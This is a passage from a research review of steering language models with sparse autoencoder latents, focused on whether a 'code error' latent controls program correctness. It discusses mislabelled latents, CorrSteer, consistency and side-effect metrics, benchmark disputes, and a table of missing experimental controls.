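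Labels can also be wrong about which inputs activate a latent. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, examined a Llama 3.1 latent automatically labelled "references to coffee". It was active on the letters "coff", including in "coffin". When they suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". Prompts about drinks would not have exposed the mistake. Asking directly whether code contains a bug could miss a mistake in the code error latent's label for the same reason.

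*CorrSteer* tries to avoid the problem by measuring latent activations while the model writes its answer. It correlates each latent's activation with whether the answer was correct, then adds the latent with the highest correlation in each layer. In Gemma 2 2B, this raised accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 52.2 to 56.3 per cent. On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, accuracy was 54.7 per cent without steering and at most 54.4 per cent with it.

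In the 2025 preprint, some of the latents selected for multiple-choice tests were for structured output, so part of the MMLU gain may come from answering in the right format. The method seems to help a model meet fixed requirements, and the preprint makes a similar point. Writing a program is more like solving a GSM8K problem than answering a multiple-choice question, because each line depends on the ones before it. The preprint does not include any tests on code.

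A latent may still activate because the answer is going well, without helping to produce it. One version of the method therefore keeps only latents that improve accuracy on separate validation questions. The summary of the ICML 2026 paper describes a similar check, where *CorrSteer* amplifies each chosen latent and measures whether performance improves. Tahimic and Cheng could have used their tuning tasks to run this check on the top 20 latents by separation score instead of only the first.

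### Results that depend on the layer and the prompt

Ronge and colleagues tried to replicate Anthropic's steering on Llama 3.1 8B, using public SAEs for all 32 layers. The basic method worked. When they amplified a coffee latent in layer 18, the model continued "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita. They did not attempt the code error experiments, so none of these studies has replicated the invented traceback.

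They also found that small changes in the set-up could alter the result:

- A tennis latent changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer at strength 1 and to tennis at strength 2.
- A latent for coffee and health produced coffee at strength 5, "a simple cup of hot tea" at 6, and faulty grammar at 8.
- Three latents in different layers had the same label, "references to coffee". At strength 5, the one in layer 6 made the model repeat "coffee" over and over, the one in layer 19 produced a sensible paragraph about coffee, and the one in layer 29 left the margarita in place.

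Some of this apparent fragility may be noise. The study reports one 70-token continuation per setting, sampled at temperature 0.5 with a fixed random seed. Even so, two of its tables give different unsteered continuations of "My favorite drink is", one about mojito recipes and the other about memories of drinking mojitos. If the model's output varies that much without steering, the switch from baseball to soccer may have little to do with the tennis latent. The differences between the three coffee latents are too large to explain this way. Measuring how often each effect occurs over many samples and prompts would answer the objection, both for this study and for Anthropic's three clamps.

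Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, measured consistency more directly. Duan added one latent's direction at the last token of many different texts and recorded the change in the scores of all possible next tokens. If $\Delta\ell_i$ is the change on text $i$ and $\overline{\Delta\ell}$ is the average change over $n$ texts, the consistency is

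$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|\cos\left(\Delta\ell_i,\; \overline{\Delta\ell}\right)\right|$$

$S$ is 1 if the latent changes the scores along the same line in every text, even if the direction along that line is reversed in some texts. The average $S$ for groups of latents was between 0.80 and 0.88 in the tiny model Pythia-70M and between 0.54 and 0.61 in GPT-2-small, but only about 0.2 in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. In the two larger models, a latent's effect depended mostly on the text.

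Tahimic and Cheng's 11 repairs and 17 breakages are consistent with an effect that varies from task to task. Their average over 388 tasks is better evidence than one example, but it can't show whether the latent helps with one kind of task and harms another. Grouping the tasks by type, or checking whether the same programs change when the prompt is reworded, would show this.

### Damage to other abilities

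Steering a model towards correct code is of little use if it makes the model worse at everything else. Such a result would also be poor evidence that the latent represents correctness, since a direction that disturbs many abilities probably has a more general role.

Duan studied whether the side effects of steering can be predicted beforehand, measuring them as the number of latents in a later layer that changed noticeably, divided by the size of the effect on the next-token scores. For 300 latents in each of four language models, Duan recorded properties such as how closely a latent's direction resembles others in the dictionary, then fitted a predictor of which latents would steer cleanly. In Llama-3.1-8B, the latents predicted to be cleanest disturbed 0.209 later latents per unit of effect, against 0.281 for those predicted to be worst. The difference was much smaller in Gemma-2-2B, the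 model in Tahimic and Cheng's experiments, at 0.433 against 0.450.

A change in later latents doesn't necessarily mean that the model has lost an ability. For example, a latent for a misspelt variable may normally affect latents for error messages. Duan also used a strength of 1, far below the 29 that Tahimic and Cheng added to Gemma. In GPT-2, the cleaner latents' advantage on this measure had already weakened at a strength of 2, so the predictions may not hold for steering strong enough to rewrite a program.

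*CorrSteer* proposes a Side Effect Ratio, which is simple to apply to code:

$$\mathrm{SER} = \frac{\text{answers that became wrong}}{\text{answers that changed between right and wrong}}$$

Its steering had a ratio of 0.202 on MMLU, compared with 0.407 for fine-tuning, which retrains the model's weights. Adding latent 11225 to Gemma broke 17 of the 28 programs whose result changed, a ratio of 0.61. Any ratio above 0.5 is a net loss. But the ratio only counts damage on the test the steering is meant to improve, so a model could have a low ratio and still lose its ability to translate French.

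Ronge and colleagues report that Anthropic researchers steered with 29 latents and found no significant loss on MMLU, a broad benchmark, at strengths between −5 and 5. Ronge and colleagues point out that a latent with no effect on anything would also pass this test. An experiment therefore has to measure the intended effect and the damage at the same steering strength. Wu and colleagues measured both together and found that stronger steering made models follow instructions less well under every steering method they tried.

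An experimenter could check whether steering a correctness latent affects more than code by testing the steered model on general knowledge questions and ordinary writing as well as programs. A modest loss on the non-code tasks would not rule out a role in correctness. But if steering harmed performance equally on every task, general damage to the model could explain its effect on code.

### Are SAE latents good handles at all?

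The steering scores in the table above make latents look like a poor tool. Wu and colleagues gave each text three marks from 0 to 2, for including the concept ($c$), following the instruction ($i$) and fluency ($f$), and combined them as a harmonic mean:

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

Marks of 2, 1 and 2 give a score of 1.5, but a zero on any mark makes the whole score zero, as happens when a model repeats the concept and ignores the question. Every concept was the label of an SAE latent, which should have favoured the SAEs. The difference-of-means directions needed only 144 labelled texts per concept.

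Wu and colleagues attribute at least part of the poor result to the labels. An automatic system wrote these labels, and it tends to describe single words and miss abstract ideas. *Steering LLMs?*, published as a partial rebuttal, tested this explanation by running posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, through Gemma 2 9B and labelling each latent with the user-chosen tag, such as "baseball", that best fitted its activity. With the new labels, steering on several of the sites came close to Wu and colleagues' score for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs less compute, but prompting still scored higher.

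Wu and colleagues start with a concept and test how well anyone can steer towards it. The rebuttal instead takes the 50 best matches between latents and tags on each site and measures how well those latents steer. This shows that some latents can be used to steer effectively towards the concepts they represent. It doesn't help somebody who wants to steer towards a particular concept, such as correct code, if the dictionary has no good latent for it.

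The new tags were also easier, since prompting scored higher on them too. The LoRA score comes from the original concepts, so LoRA might also have scored higher on the new tags. According to the rebuttal, the original experiment applied one strength to all latents, but Wu and colleagues say they chose the best strength for each concept. If they did, the rebuttal's separate tuning of each latent explains less of the improvement.

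Both benchmarks reward a model for mentioning a topic, but topic doesn't distinguish a correct program from a faulty one, so neither benchmark measures correctness. Poor steering also wouldn't prove that the model doesn't use a latent. The rebuttal describes steering as "controlled damage", which is a drawback in a product but acceptable in a causal experiment. To test whether a latent drives error handling, ablations at natural activation levels matter more than a comparison with prompting. That comparison matters to people who want better programs, since they would first try a clearer prompt or a second attempt.

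### Controls in the code experiments

No code experiment has all six controls. In the table, "partial" covers several kinds of incomplete test. Templeton and colleagues compared the code error latent with a difference vector but not with random directions, and Tahimic and Cheng used one unrelated latent as a control. The Qwen2.5-Coder and DiffuCoder directions can combine many latents, but neither experiment separates the latents' contributions. For unrelated abilities, "partial" means the experiment counted damage to other programs but tested nothing besides code.

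| Control | Claude 3 Sonnet | Gemma 2, latent added | Gemma 2, direction removed | CodeCircuit | Qwen2.5-Coder | DiffuCoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions of equal size | Partial | Partial | Partial | Not reported | Not reported | Present |
| Results at several strengths | Partial | Partial | Absent | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Several latents changed together | Absent | Absent | Absent | Not reported | Partial | Partial |
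| Choice based on effect on the output | Absent | Absent | Absent | Present | Not reported | Partial |
| Many programs tested | Absent | Present | Present | Absent | Present | Present |
| Unrelated abilities tested | Not reported | Partial | Absent | Not reported | Partial | Partial |
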